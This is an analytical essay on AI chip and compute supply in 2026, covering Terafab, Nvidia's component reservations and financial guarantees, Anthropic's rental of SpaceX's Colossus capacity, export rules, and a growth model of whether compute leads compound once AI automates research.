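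Terafab's target is a million wafers a month, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for processors. InternetUA's *Terafab Маска планує вийти на масштаби Samsung із виробництва чипів* (2026) dates this to 2032, while Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* puts it after 2032. The memory output would match or exceed Samsung's present DRAM capacity. The processor output would be more than twice TSMC's N3 output of around 133,000 wafers a month in late 2025.

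The money committed so far is small relative to these numbers. The initial investment is $16.8 billion, about a quarter of what TSMC plans to spend in 2026 alone, and TSMC already has the factories, engineers and suppliers that Terafab would have to find. Analysts have suggested the full project could cost up to $300 billion, according to HotHardware's *Elon Musk Says Terafab Mega AI Chip Factory Will Be The Largest*. Musk also intends to use 80% of the output in space, so even a successful Terafab might not supply many chips to xAI's data centers on the ground.

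Terafab was still at an early stage in November 2026, and it may not be independent of TSMC. On TSMC's October earnings call, Wei said the two companies were discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity, and that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. TSMC could probably get such a factory working sooner than Musk could, but it would presumably want to sell some of the output to its other customers.

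### What can arrive before 2028

All of these routes still need a data center with enough electricity. They differ in which other shortages they avoid and how soon they could matter.

| Route | What it avoids | What it still needs | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU or Trainium with CoWoS | Nvidia's queue and margin | TSMC wafers and packaging, HBM | Millions in use |
| TPU or Trainium with Intel packaging | Also CoWoS | TSMC wafers, HBM | Preparing for 2027, reported large order for 2028 |
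| Frozen V2 | Nvidia, CoWoS and probably most HBM | Extra wafers | Reported early production in 2027 |
| Chips from Samsung's foundry | TSMC wafers | Samsung's capacity, and HBM for most designs | Some in production, 4-nanometre lines full |
| Terafab | In principle, all outside chip suppliers | Factories, equipment and skilled staff | Early stage, full output in 2032 or later |

Before 2028, only the first route is likely to provide large amounts of compute, and it uses the same wafers and memory as Nvidia. Intel's packaging could add some compute in 2027 if enough processor dies and HBM are available. If Intel packaged 500,000 TPUs that year that TSMC could not have packaged, they would amount to 1.15 million H100e at the TPUv7's speed. That is about 6% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and would be a much smaller fraction of the total by 2027. But it is nearly as much as Anthropic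 was using at the end of 2025, so it could change the compute ratio noticeably if one lab got all of it.

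## When preferential supply breaks the tie

A supplier could upset the balance between labs by redirecting a small share of its output. Each leading lab uses a small part of the world's compute, so sending 1% or 2% of a year's new chips to one lab instead of another would substantially change the ratio of their compute.

### How little preference it takes

Chip sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that total triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, they will deliver another 40 million. One percent of those deliveries is 0.4 million H100e, a third of what Anthropic was probably using at the start of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic each quadruple their compute, OpenAI will go from 1.743 million to 6.97 million H100e and Anthropic from 1.19 million to 4.76 million. OpenAI will then still have 1.46 times as much as Anthropic, unless someone redirects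 part of the new supply.

| Share of the year's new supply redirected | Ratio if OpenAI gains and Anthropic loses | Ratio if OpenAI gains and other buyers lose | Ratio if Anthropic gains and OpenAI loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 1% | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| 2% | 1.96 | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| 3% | 2.30 | 1.72 | 0.97 |

The calculation assumes every chip starts running as soon as the seller delivers it, and its growth rates for 2026 are extrapolations. The starting figures are also uncertain enough that the error in the 1.46 ratio could easily be larger than the effect of a 1% shift.

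Losing one percent of world supply, or about 0.4 million H100e, would also matter to a single lab. In this example, it would cut Anthropic's deliveries of about 3.6 million new H100e by 11%. But labs and their suppliers now sign deals much larger than this. The lost compute is equivalent to about 160,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which would cost roughly $5–6 billion and need a little over 0.4 GW at OpenAI's 2025 rate.

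### Nvidia's reserved components

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware. Multi-year memory purchases account for most of both increases. Nvidia expects to take $69 billion of the total by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and the remaining $26 billion later.

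Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* claims that Nvidia's strategy "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and other contractors. If so, labs that use TPUs or Trainium would lose compute relative to labs that use Nvidia's GPUs.

One way to test the claim is to compare what Nvidia has reserved with what it needs. Its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, and it expects 75% more in fiscal 2028, or about $740 billion. At a gross margin of 72–73%, the production costs for that revenue would be $200–208 billion. Nvidia's commitments for the year, at $203 billion, fall within that range. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia will use some of the parts in later years and some of its production costs fall outside these commitments. But it suggests that Nvidia is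 buying what it needs to meet its own forecast, rather than stockpiling parts to keep them from others.

Nvidia's good use of memory doesn't help a rival that can't get any, so the effect on rivals has to be judged separately. There is some evidence of a squeeze in packaging. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's advance bookings for 2026 at 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers, more than half of TSMC's projected output. It also cites a report that in late 2025 TSMC couldn't give Google all the packaging capacity it had requested through Broadcom.

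This is more direct evidence than the forecasts of a TPU shortage in 2028, but it doesn't show that Nvidia's bookings were the cause. Google may have asked for more than it needed, as buyers tend to in a shortage, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that memory was scarcer than packaging at the time. Nvidia's bookings are more than double the 377,000 wafers it used in 2025, but TSMC has been expanding quickly too. "More than half" is consistent with Nvidia's 58.5% share in 2025, so the bookings don't clearly show that rivals are getting a smaller share.

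The case is stronger for memory. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from about 45% to over 75% in two years, and its newest commitments are concentrated there. Micron's chief executive said in September that customers had already contracted for more than 75% of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). But that figure covers all of Micron's customers, and four hyperscalers were among the first 16 to sign its long-term agreements. Google and Amazon can reserve memory as Nvidia does, and both can afford to. Memory makers also have reason to keep them as customers, because a maker that sold nearly everything to Nvidia would have little bargaining power when the shortage ended.

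Even if Nvidia takes parts from its rivals, the effect on any two labs is diluted because Nvidia sells to so many buyers. Suppose its reservations replace 0.4 million H100e of TPUs and Trainium chips with the same amount of GPUs. Anthropic would have received half of the lost chips and gets none of the extra GPUs, while OpenAI gets a fifth of them. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's in the earlier example then rises from 1.46 to 1.55. Transferring the full 0.4 million H100e directly from Anthropic to OpenAI would have raised it to 1.69.

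Some of Nvidia's spending also adds capacity instead of taking it from someone else. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, which are due to add supply in 2027 and 2028. In November, Nvidia announced further agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for additional substrate capacity. If Nvidia pays for a production line that nobody would otherwise have built, its rivals lose nothing at first. If the supplier would have expanded anyway, rivals may lose later, because Nvidia will have first claim on the new output.

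Competition law offers some protection, but it works slowly. In 2009, the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for conduct between 2002 and 2007, including rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of certain processors from Intel. It took until 2024 for the EU's highest court to confirm that the fine could not stand. A lab short of chips in 2027 could hardly wait that long. It would also be hard to argue that Nvidia broke the law by buying parts it needed, unless it had paid suppliers to turn rivals away.

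### OpenAI's memory deals

A lab can also try to reserve parts itself. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix and announced a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That is more than Samsung's entire current DRAM output, if the comparisons with Musk's planned Terafab are right. The target probably described how much memory OpenAI's data centers might eventually need, since it can't have been a realistic order for 2026.

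It is unclear how much of this has turned into firm orders. SK hynix and Samsung publish only combined totals for their long-term agreements, so OpenAI might have signed one, might still be negotiating with Samsung, or might have left the buying to the companies that supply its servers. The deals are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has secured more memory than its rivals.

A much smaller deal could still matter. At the B300's ratio of memory to computing speed, 0.4 million H100e need about 46 million gigabytes of HBM, or 1.3 million of Micron's 36-gigabyte stacks. A lab that had reserved those stacks would still need processors. OpenAI could use the stacks in Jalapeño, the chip it is developing with Broadcom. An analyst on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) said OpenAI claims the chip is better than Blackwell. But OpenAI would also have to find leading-edge wafers and packaging to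 make it.

Alternatively, a lab could supply memory to a chip designer in exchange for finished accelerators. This might work well with a designer that had spare processors but no memory. Nvidia would have less reason to agree because it has already reserved so much memory. If no designer wanted the memory, the lab could perhaps resell it at a profit, but to turn the money into compute, it would still have to find someone with chips to sell or rent.

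The memory makers also want guaranteed payment. Take-or-pay contracts with large deposits are easier for a hyperscaler with large profits to accept than for OpenAI, which has needed Nvidia's help to secure a building.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee payments on a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing in Ohio. OpenAI is to lease about 4.25 GW there for 20 years, in nine buildings that will, with limited exceptions, contain only Nvidia systems. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails to pay. That would be about $25 billion per gigawatt, or just over $1.2 billion per gigawatt for each year of the leases.

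Lenders want to know that the tenant will still be paying rent in 10 or 20 years. Colette Kress said on Nvidia's August earnings call that the labs were growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles can support". A promise from Nvidia to pay if OpenAI defaults should persuade more lenders to finance the campus, at lower interest rates. Nvidia isn't lending OpenAI the money, and by November it had made no payments under any of its guarantees.

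The campus would have more than twice the 1.9 GW that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and Nvidia expects it to hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation of hardware. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes Kress as saying Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 GW there.

Kress said that Nvidia would also provide credit support for nearly 2 GW for another leading lab, which she didn't name. Suppose that lab and OpenAI would otherwise have 12 GW each, and that neither could have found another site without Nvidia. The Ohio campus alone would give OpenAI 1.35 times the other lab's capacity, but the other lab's guarantee would reduce that to 1.16 times. If OpenAI could have financed a similar campus on its own, perhaps at a higher interest rate, Nvidia's guarantee would have changed the ratio much less.

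The effect on other labs depends on who backs them. Google and Meta can borrow cheaply without Nvidia, so Nvidia's support may help OpenAI keep up with them while widening its lead over a poorer lab. Kress expected labs that needed Nvidia's financial help to account for roughly a quarter of the company's business in fiscal 2028. Based on the forecast she gave in August, that would be about $180 billion in sales, so Nvidia's decisions about whom to support could affect much more than one campus.

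However, the first building isn't due until fiscal 2029, which starts in February 2028, so the guarantee can't change the compute ratio in 2027 except by helping OpenAI plan. It also secures space for chips but doesn't secure the chips themselves, and Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through fiscal 2028. Because the buildings are reserved for Nvidia's systems, OpenAI probably can't fill them with Jalapeño chips if GPUs arrive late.

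Nvidia's own interests limit how much it will back OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that investors disliked how circular these deals were, and that Nvidia had been discussing up to $250 billion of guaranteed capacity for OpenAI in Ohio, more than twice the final figure. Since becoming interim chief executive, Kress has said that land, power and buildings will be a priority in future financing, but that such deals need careful examination. Nvidia's exposure rises as each building opens and then falls as OpenAI pays its rent, so a default by OpenAI would hurt Nvidia most in the early years.

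A default could also reverse the preference. Kress told investors that Nvidia could redeploy its systems to other customers. If the other lab in the example took over the campus before OpenAI had used any of it, OpenAI would have 12 GW and the other lab would have 16.25 GW, or more if it also kept its own 2 GW of supported capacity.

Nvidia has also signed data center leases of about 15 years each, starting in fiscal 2028 and 2029. According to Peddie, it expects to pass these leases to other companies. If usable sites are scarce by then, Nvidia will also be able to favour a customer by giving it a site, even if it allocates its chips even-handedly.

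### Cloud owners with their own labs

Google has the most obvious opportunity to favour its own lab, because it supplies Google DeepMind and some of DeepMind's competitors from the same fleet. It was probably running 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that fleet tripled in 2026, moving 4% of it from cloud customers to DeepMind would provide 0.4 million H100e, as much as 1% of the world's new supply.

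Google wouldn't have to break a contract to favor itself over outside labs. It could keep more of its new TPUs, decline to renew an agreement when it expired, or offer cloud customers only older chips. Outsiders would have trouble telling this apart from an ordinary shortage. Google said on its February 2026 earnings call that its cloud business would get just over half of its machine-learning compute that year. As Epoch AI points out, that share includes the compute used to serve the Gemini models Google sells to companies. The cloud share could therefore stay the same while outside labs got less of it.

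Google has mostly been willing to sell TPU capacity to competitors. It agreed to supply Anthropic with gigawatts of it while it was short enough of compute to rent GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic instead of keeping it for xAI. Both companies evidently decided that the revenue was worth more than denying a competitor compute. They may decide differently if AI research becomes much more valuable, since the revenue would then have to make up for a larger loss.

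Amazon is harder to classify, because it rents to both OpenAI and Anthropic and also develops its own models. In August, it agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Even if these are only as fast as the B200, they equal about 5 million H100e, so directing 8% of them to one lab would match the 1% shift. Amazon might do this for ordinary commercial reasons, such as a longer contract, without trying to help one lab beat the other.

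Cloud companies do have a lot to lose if they neglect their tenants. Kress put the cloud industry's backlog of services ordered but not yet delivered at more than $2 trillion. A company that failed to deliver contracted capacity could owe compensation, and other customers would be wary of relying on it. Tenants can also go elsewhere. Kress expected the neoclouds that work with Nvidia to have 8 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 GW a year earlier, although hyperscalers are renting some of it themselves.

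In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing resources and make it harder for the labs to switch suppliers. The report did not require any company to change how it allocated chips. A rule requiring equal treatment would be difficult to enforce while every customer wants more chips than it can get. Such a rule might do more to stop a cloud owner from cancelling a rival's service than to make it share new capacity fairly.

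### Export rules and priority orders

Government decisions about which countries get chips have so far affected the gap between American and Chinese labs more than the gaps among American ones. In January 2026, the United States began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200, an older chip, to China. An applicant has to certify that the sale won't delay American orders or use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve them. IFP links this condition to two proposals in Congress to put American buyers first, the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act.

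IFP estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million H200s, which would give Chinese labs about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a million H200s would equal more than half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

American customers could lose more compute than China gained. IFP calculates that if memory supply can't expand, making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s. For a million H200s, the loss would be 1.7 million H100e, or about 4% of the new supply in the earlier calculation, but it would be spread across many buyers. The labs that depend most on Nvidia would lose slightly relative to those that use other chips, although this isn't certain because Google's TPUv7 uses the same type of memory.

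Actual exports have been far smaller. Nvidia reported that H200 sales to China were less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, which puts them below $890 million. At the $27,000 per chip that IFP cites, that would be fewer than 33,000 chips. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, then reportedly moved some manufacturing capacity to Vera Rubin while it waited for Chinese approval.

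A rule that put American buyers first would do little to separate the five leading labs, because all of them are American. To do that, the government would have to favour a particular company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a way to do this in an emergency. Presidents have used the act to make American companies fill certain orders ahead of others, for example to get supplies to vaccine makers during COVID-19. If the government decided that one lab's work was necessary for national defence, it could put that lab's order for 160,000 GPUs ahead of everyone else's.

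Such an order would be easier to impose on Nvidia or Micron than on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so it could more readily change who receives finished chips than how many TSMC makes. The favoured lab might also have to use the chips for government work, which would limit the benefit to its own research. Other labs and cloud companies, some of which also have defence contracts, would surely object. The government might find it simpler to buy capacity from several labs.

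### How long an advantage lasts

The advantage from a single preferential delivery shrinks as both labs grow. Suppose a supplier moves 1% of 2026's new chips from Anthropic to OpenAI, but doesn't favour either lab in 2027. Suppose also that the 2027 deliveries are large enough to quadruple again the totals each lab would have had without the transfer. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's then falls from 1.69 at the end of 2026 to 1.52 a year later. To keep it at 1.69, the supplier would have to favour OpenAI again in 2027. If world supply had tripled again, this second transfer would still be 1% of new supply, but it would have grown from 0.4 million to 1.2 million H100e.

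The disadvantaged lab can also rent. A block the size of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, would lower the ratio from 1.69 to 1.58 at the end of the first year. At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, replacing the whole 0.4 million would cost about $1.3 billion a month, or $16 billion a year. The chips would cost only $5–6 billion to buy, though the rent also covers the building and electricity. Anthropic, with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, could afford the rent for a while. A lab with less money might not, and even Anthropic would need to find an owner willing to give up that much capacity.

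If the lab can't rent suitable compute, it has to wait for new capacity. Anthropic has linked its recent growth to compute it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a lab that discovered a shortfall in early 2027 might not fill it until mid-2028. A preference is therefore most likely to last if it is a long contract for something rivals can't quickly buy elsewhere and the favoured lab already has everything else it needs to use it. The Ohio leases last long enough, but OpenAI still has to get the GPUs. A five-year memory contract held by Google may be more useful to DeepMind, because Google already has its own chip design, a large allocation at TSMC and data centers, though it would still have to choose DeepMind over its cloud customers.

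## Does shared supply explain how close the labs are?

Since 2024 the labs' best models have been close in ability, and all the labs have been short of chips. OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, so if the shortage keeps the models close, it doesn't do so by giving every lab the same amount.

### How often the lead changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4, at a little over three months.

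These figures track models, and a lab can take the lead from its own older model, so they may overstate how often one lab overtook another. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic took its first new lead in about two years when Claude Fable 5 came first in June 2026, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so one point is less than a month of progress. A one-point lead is also not very secure, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, which can shift them slightly.

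GPT-4's long lead is some evidence against the idea that shortages keep labs close. Nvidia's chips were also scarce in 2023, yet OpenAI stayed ahead for longer than any lab has since. It had trained GPT-4 before the rush for chips began, and the shortage may have made it harder for rivals to catch up. That would be consistent with the earlier two-lab calculation, in which a severe shortage tends to preserve an existing lead.

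### Compute beside capability

Converting a compute ratio and a capability gap into time makes them easier to compare. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a lab with a quarter of OpenAI's compute has roughly what OpenAI had a year earlier. For a compute ratio *r*, the delay is ln *r* / ln 4 years. If capability depended only on compute, multiplying this delay by 15 points a year would give the expected gap on the index.

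| Lab | OpenAI's compute ÷ this lab's, Dec 2025 | Delay behind OpenAI | Expected gap on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.1 | Under 1 month | 1 point |
| Anthropic | 1.5 | 3 months | 4 points |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.8 | 5 months | 6 points |
| xAI | 2.8 | 9 months | 11 points |

Even a compute ratio of nearly three therefore implies a delay of less than a year. A shortage could keep the labs' models fairly close without equalizing their compute, as long as it prevented much larger ratios, such as ten to one, which would imply a delay of about 20 months.

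The top of the table fits the index reasonably well. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, with Claude Opus 4.7 close behind, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*. But by June Anthropic was a point ahead of OpenAI, although based on its compute at the end of 2025 it would have been four points behind. This may be partly because the two labs were closer in research compute than in total compute.

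Meta had plenty of chips but was still behind. Its AI lab had about five-sixths of Anthropic's compute, so by this calculation it should have been less than two months behind. The parent company owned about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI was renting. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as "spending big to try to catch up". Meta had made frontier AI a priority only in late 2025, and new chips can't immediately replace a team's experience. xAI had about half of Anthropic's compute, so it should have been nearly six months behind Anthropic.

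DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are outside the five labs, seem closer to OpenAI than their compute would predict. Epoch AI thinks the five labs probably have more compute than any other developers in the world, which implies that DeepSeek and Alibaba had no more than xAI. By the calculation above, their models should have been at least nine months and 11 points behind OpenAI's. But Epoch AI described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality", and Tech Jack Solutions puts Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni within three or four points of GPT-5.4 Pro, a gap equivalent to about three months.

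That figure is secondhand, and the index may overstate the ability of some models, because developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions some evidence of this among open-weight models. Even if Alibaba's true gap was twice as large, it would be smaller than the difference in compute implies. Developers whose compute differed by a factor of nearly three or more have apparently produced models of similar measured ability, so equal compute can't be the whole reason the labs are close.

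### Anthropic runs short

The best evidence for the claim is Anthropic's experience in early 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Chiam and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added $6 billion of that in February alone and would have added more with more compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold, while the company had planned for tenfold growth (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)).

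The immediate obstacle was that little capacity was for sale, not a lack of money. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round in February, about nine times its compute bill for the first quarter. But when Chiam and colleagues asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster, other customers had already taken everything.

Anthropic responded to its compute shortage with strict usage limits and a move towards usage-based pricing, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Some customers took their work to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*). OpenAI was short of compute too, and shut down its video product Sora to free up capacity. Several labs told Albergotti they feared they hadn't spent enough on compute (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026).

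On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The two companies then enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the expansion through their filings.

| Terms in 2026 | Capacity | Price | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 6 May | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Not announced | Not announced |
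| SpaceX's June prospectus | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, about 325,000 GPUs | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, less in May and June | 90 days, after the first three months |
| Anthropic's October prospectus | Full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in all | 90 days, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

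The June price is $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now estimates that site at 276,000 H100e, down from an earlier 300,000, and assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June. The remaining 100,000 or so GPUs were to be newer GB200s at Colossus 2, which would add about 250,000 H100e. Together the two blocks total roughly 500,000 H100e, more than 40% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

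Customers noticed the difference quickly, because Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its coding tool, on paid plans. It also stopped lowering Pro and Max subscribers' limits at peak hours and let developers send more requests to its Opus models (The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*).

It is harder to tell how much the rental added to revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, while its compute spending grew from about $3.4 billion to $5.6 billion. Most of that growth must have come from other capacity, since the SpaceX chips arrived late in the quarter. More of them were running in the third quarter, but revenue grew at a slower rate, to $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that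 demand was nearing saturation, while thezvi points to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. If either is right, compute was no longer the only thing limiting sales.

The rental also can't explain why Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June. Anthropic had been using Colossus 1 for about two weeks by then, far too short a time to develop a leading model. It took the lead while it was short of compute itself. Most of its compute spending still went to research and training, so customers probably bore much of the shortage. A lab willing to turn customers away can protect its research, at least for a while.

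### A rival with chips to rent

Anthropic's difficulties support the premise that money can't quickly enlarge supply. Despite having billions of dollars to spend and eager customers, it went through months of usage limits. It also spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which cost more per unit, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left, "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity" (Cape Fear Advisors).

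Anthropic's own forecast was part of the problem, though. If it had ordered enough chips a year or more earlier to support 80-fold growth, it might have had them, and other buyers would have had fewer. The shortage kept Anthropic from buying a lead immediately, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped a lab that had forecast demand correctly.

A bigger problem for the argument is that Anthropic got more compute by taking over chips that xAI, a competitor, already had running, so it didn't have to wait for TSMC or the memory makers. xAI would have kept about 0.9 million H100e after Anthropic took its share of both Memphis sites, compared with 1.1 million if only Colossus 1 is deducted.

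If Anthropic had otherwise stayed at its end-2025 level of 1.19 million, it would have had 0.85 times xAI's compute without the deal and nearly twice xAI's compute with it. These figures show how much one contract between rivals can change a ratio when the world's supply stays the same. They aren't estimates of the actual ratios, because Anthropic was also adding other capacity.

SpaceX had practical reasons to agree. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers, which made the site hard to use for xAI's Grok models. SpaceX's AI business had also lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $818 million (*Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, IBTimes UK). Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month would be more than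 four times that revenue each quarter. SpaceX could meanwhile keep training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

This suggests that a shortage can sometimes push labs further apart. It raises the rent a lab can get for chips it can't use well, and the lab with the fastest-growing sales may be willing to pay the most. The shortage can then help move compute from a struggling lab to one that is doing well.

Anthropic doesn't fully control the capacity it gained from SpaceX. Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short commitment so it could reclaim the chips if its own needs grew. He also reserved the right to take them back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity (Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude Code rate limits after deal with SpaceX*). Under the October terms, either company could end one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this could happen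 before Anthropic's longer-term replacements arrive. Ending the agreements would lose SpaceX a lot of revenue, but the compute ratio could shift back almost as quickly as it changed.

### Other reasons the labs may be close

Labs learn from one another's published methods and released models, so a lab with less compute can copy an advance without repeating all the experiments behind it. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which is one reason Meta offered some of them very large pay packages. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 over safety concerns, which may have given other labs time to catch up, but the pauses came too late to explain the 17 changes of lead.

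These causes are hard to separate from supply because chips have been scarce the whole time the labs have been close, leaving no recent year of plentiful supply for comparison. Figures on the orders that suppliers turned down or delayed would help most, but they are missing. If OpenAI asked for twice as many chips as it received while its rivals got nearly all they wanted, the shortage probably prevented a larger lead. If every lab received about the same fraction of its order, the shortage probably slowed them all without much changing their relative compute.

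Quarterly figures for each lab's research compute would help too, especially with the dates of its main training runs. Researchers could then check whether a lab fell behind after a data center opened late, and whether it caught up when the chips arrived. To account for copying, they would need to know when each lab adopted a new method and whether a rival had already published it. They could use hiring records to check whether improvements tended to follow the arrival of staff from a stronger lab, and training logs to measure how much work each pause delayed.

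The Colossus rental could provide a partial test. It moved a large amount of compute from one lab to another at a known time, partly because of SpaceX's technical problems. If supply largely determines how close the labs are, Anthropic's models should pull further ahead of xAI's after the months it takes to train new ones, allowing for other new compute at both labs. If xAI kept pace with much less compute, copying or better research would be a more likely explanation, unless Anthropic had used most of the rented chips to serve customers.

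## Do small compute leads compound once AI automates AI research?

People have done most AI research so far, and a lab with 1.5 times its rival's compute hasn't been able to sustain a lead in capability. The fifth premise is that small differences in compute still won't compound once AI systems do the research. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whether he is right depends mainly on how fast the easy improvements run out and whether a lab can use more AI systems as researchers without more chips for their experiments.

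### Two labs with automated researchers

Let *A* be the quality of a lab's software, measured by how much useful work its AI does per chip, and let *R* be the amount of research the lab does. A common model from growth economics gives the speed of improvement as

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(1−β) · *R*^λ

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. With λ = 0.5, four times as much research makes progress only twice as fast, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed research effort would raise *A* by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as *A* rises.

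While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *R* grows with *A* · *C*, where *C* is the lab's compute. More chips can run more AI researchers, and better software gets more research out of each chip. The equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(1−β+λ) · *C*^λ. Improving the software now speeds up research, as measured by λ, but also leaves fewer easy ideas to find, as measured by β.

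Suppose two labs start with equally good software and have constant compute, *C*₁ and *C*₂. If λ is below β, percentage growth slows at both labs, and the ratio of their software quality tends to (*C*₁/*C*₂)^(λ/(β−λ)). The lead is bounded. If λ exceeds β, growth accelerates and the ratio rises without limit. (If the two are equal, growth is steady but faster at the leading lab, so the ratio still has no limit.)

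Either way, the lab with more compute goes through the same stages as its rival, but faster by a factor of (*C*₁/*C*₂)^λ. With a compute ratio of 1.46, roughly OpenAI's over Anthropic at the end of 2025, and λ = 0.5, that factor is the square root of 1.46, or 1.21. The leader then takes about 9.9 months to reach a point that its rival reaches in 12.

The leader's software advantage at any moment depends on β. In the table, the rival's software efficiency initially triples each year, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes as the recent rate.

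| Years since AI took over research | Leader's software ÷ rival's, β = 0.6 | Leader's software ÷ rival's, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 7 | 2.4 | Over 100,000 |
| Eventually | 6.6 | No limit |

The last figures in the right-hand column are surely unrealistic, since no real software can improve forever on the same chips. The first row is more useful because it shows that the two cases look almost the same after a year, so a lab that had just automated its research would have trouble telling from its own progress which case it was in. A bounded lead can also be large. With β = 0.6, the ratio has a limit of 6.6, although it would reach only about 4.4 after 30 years.

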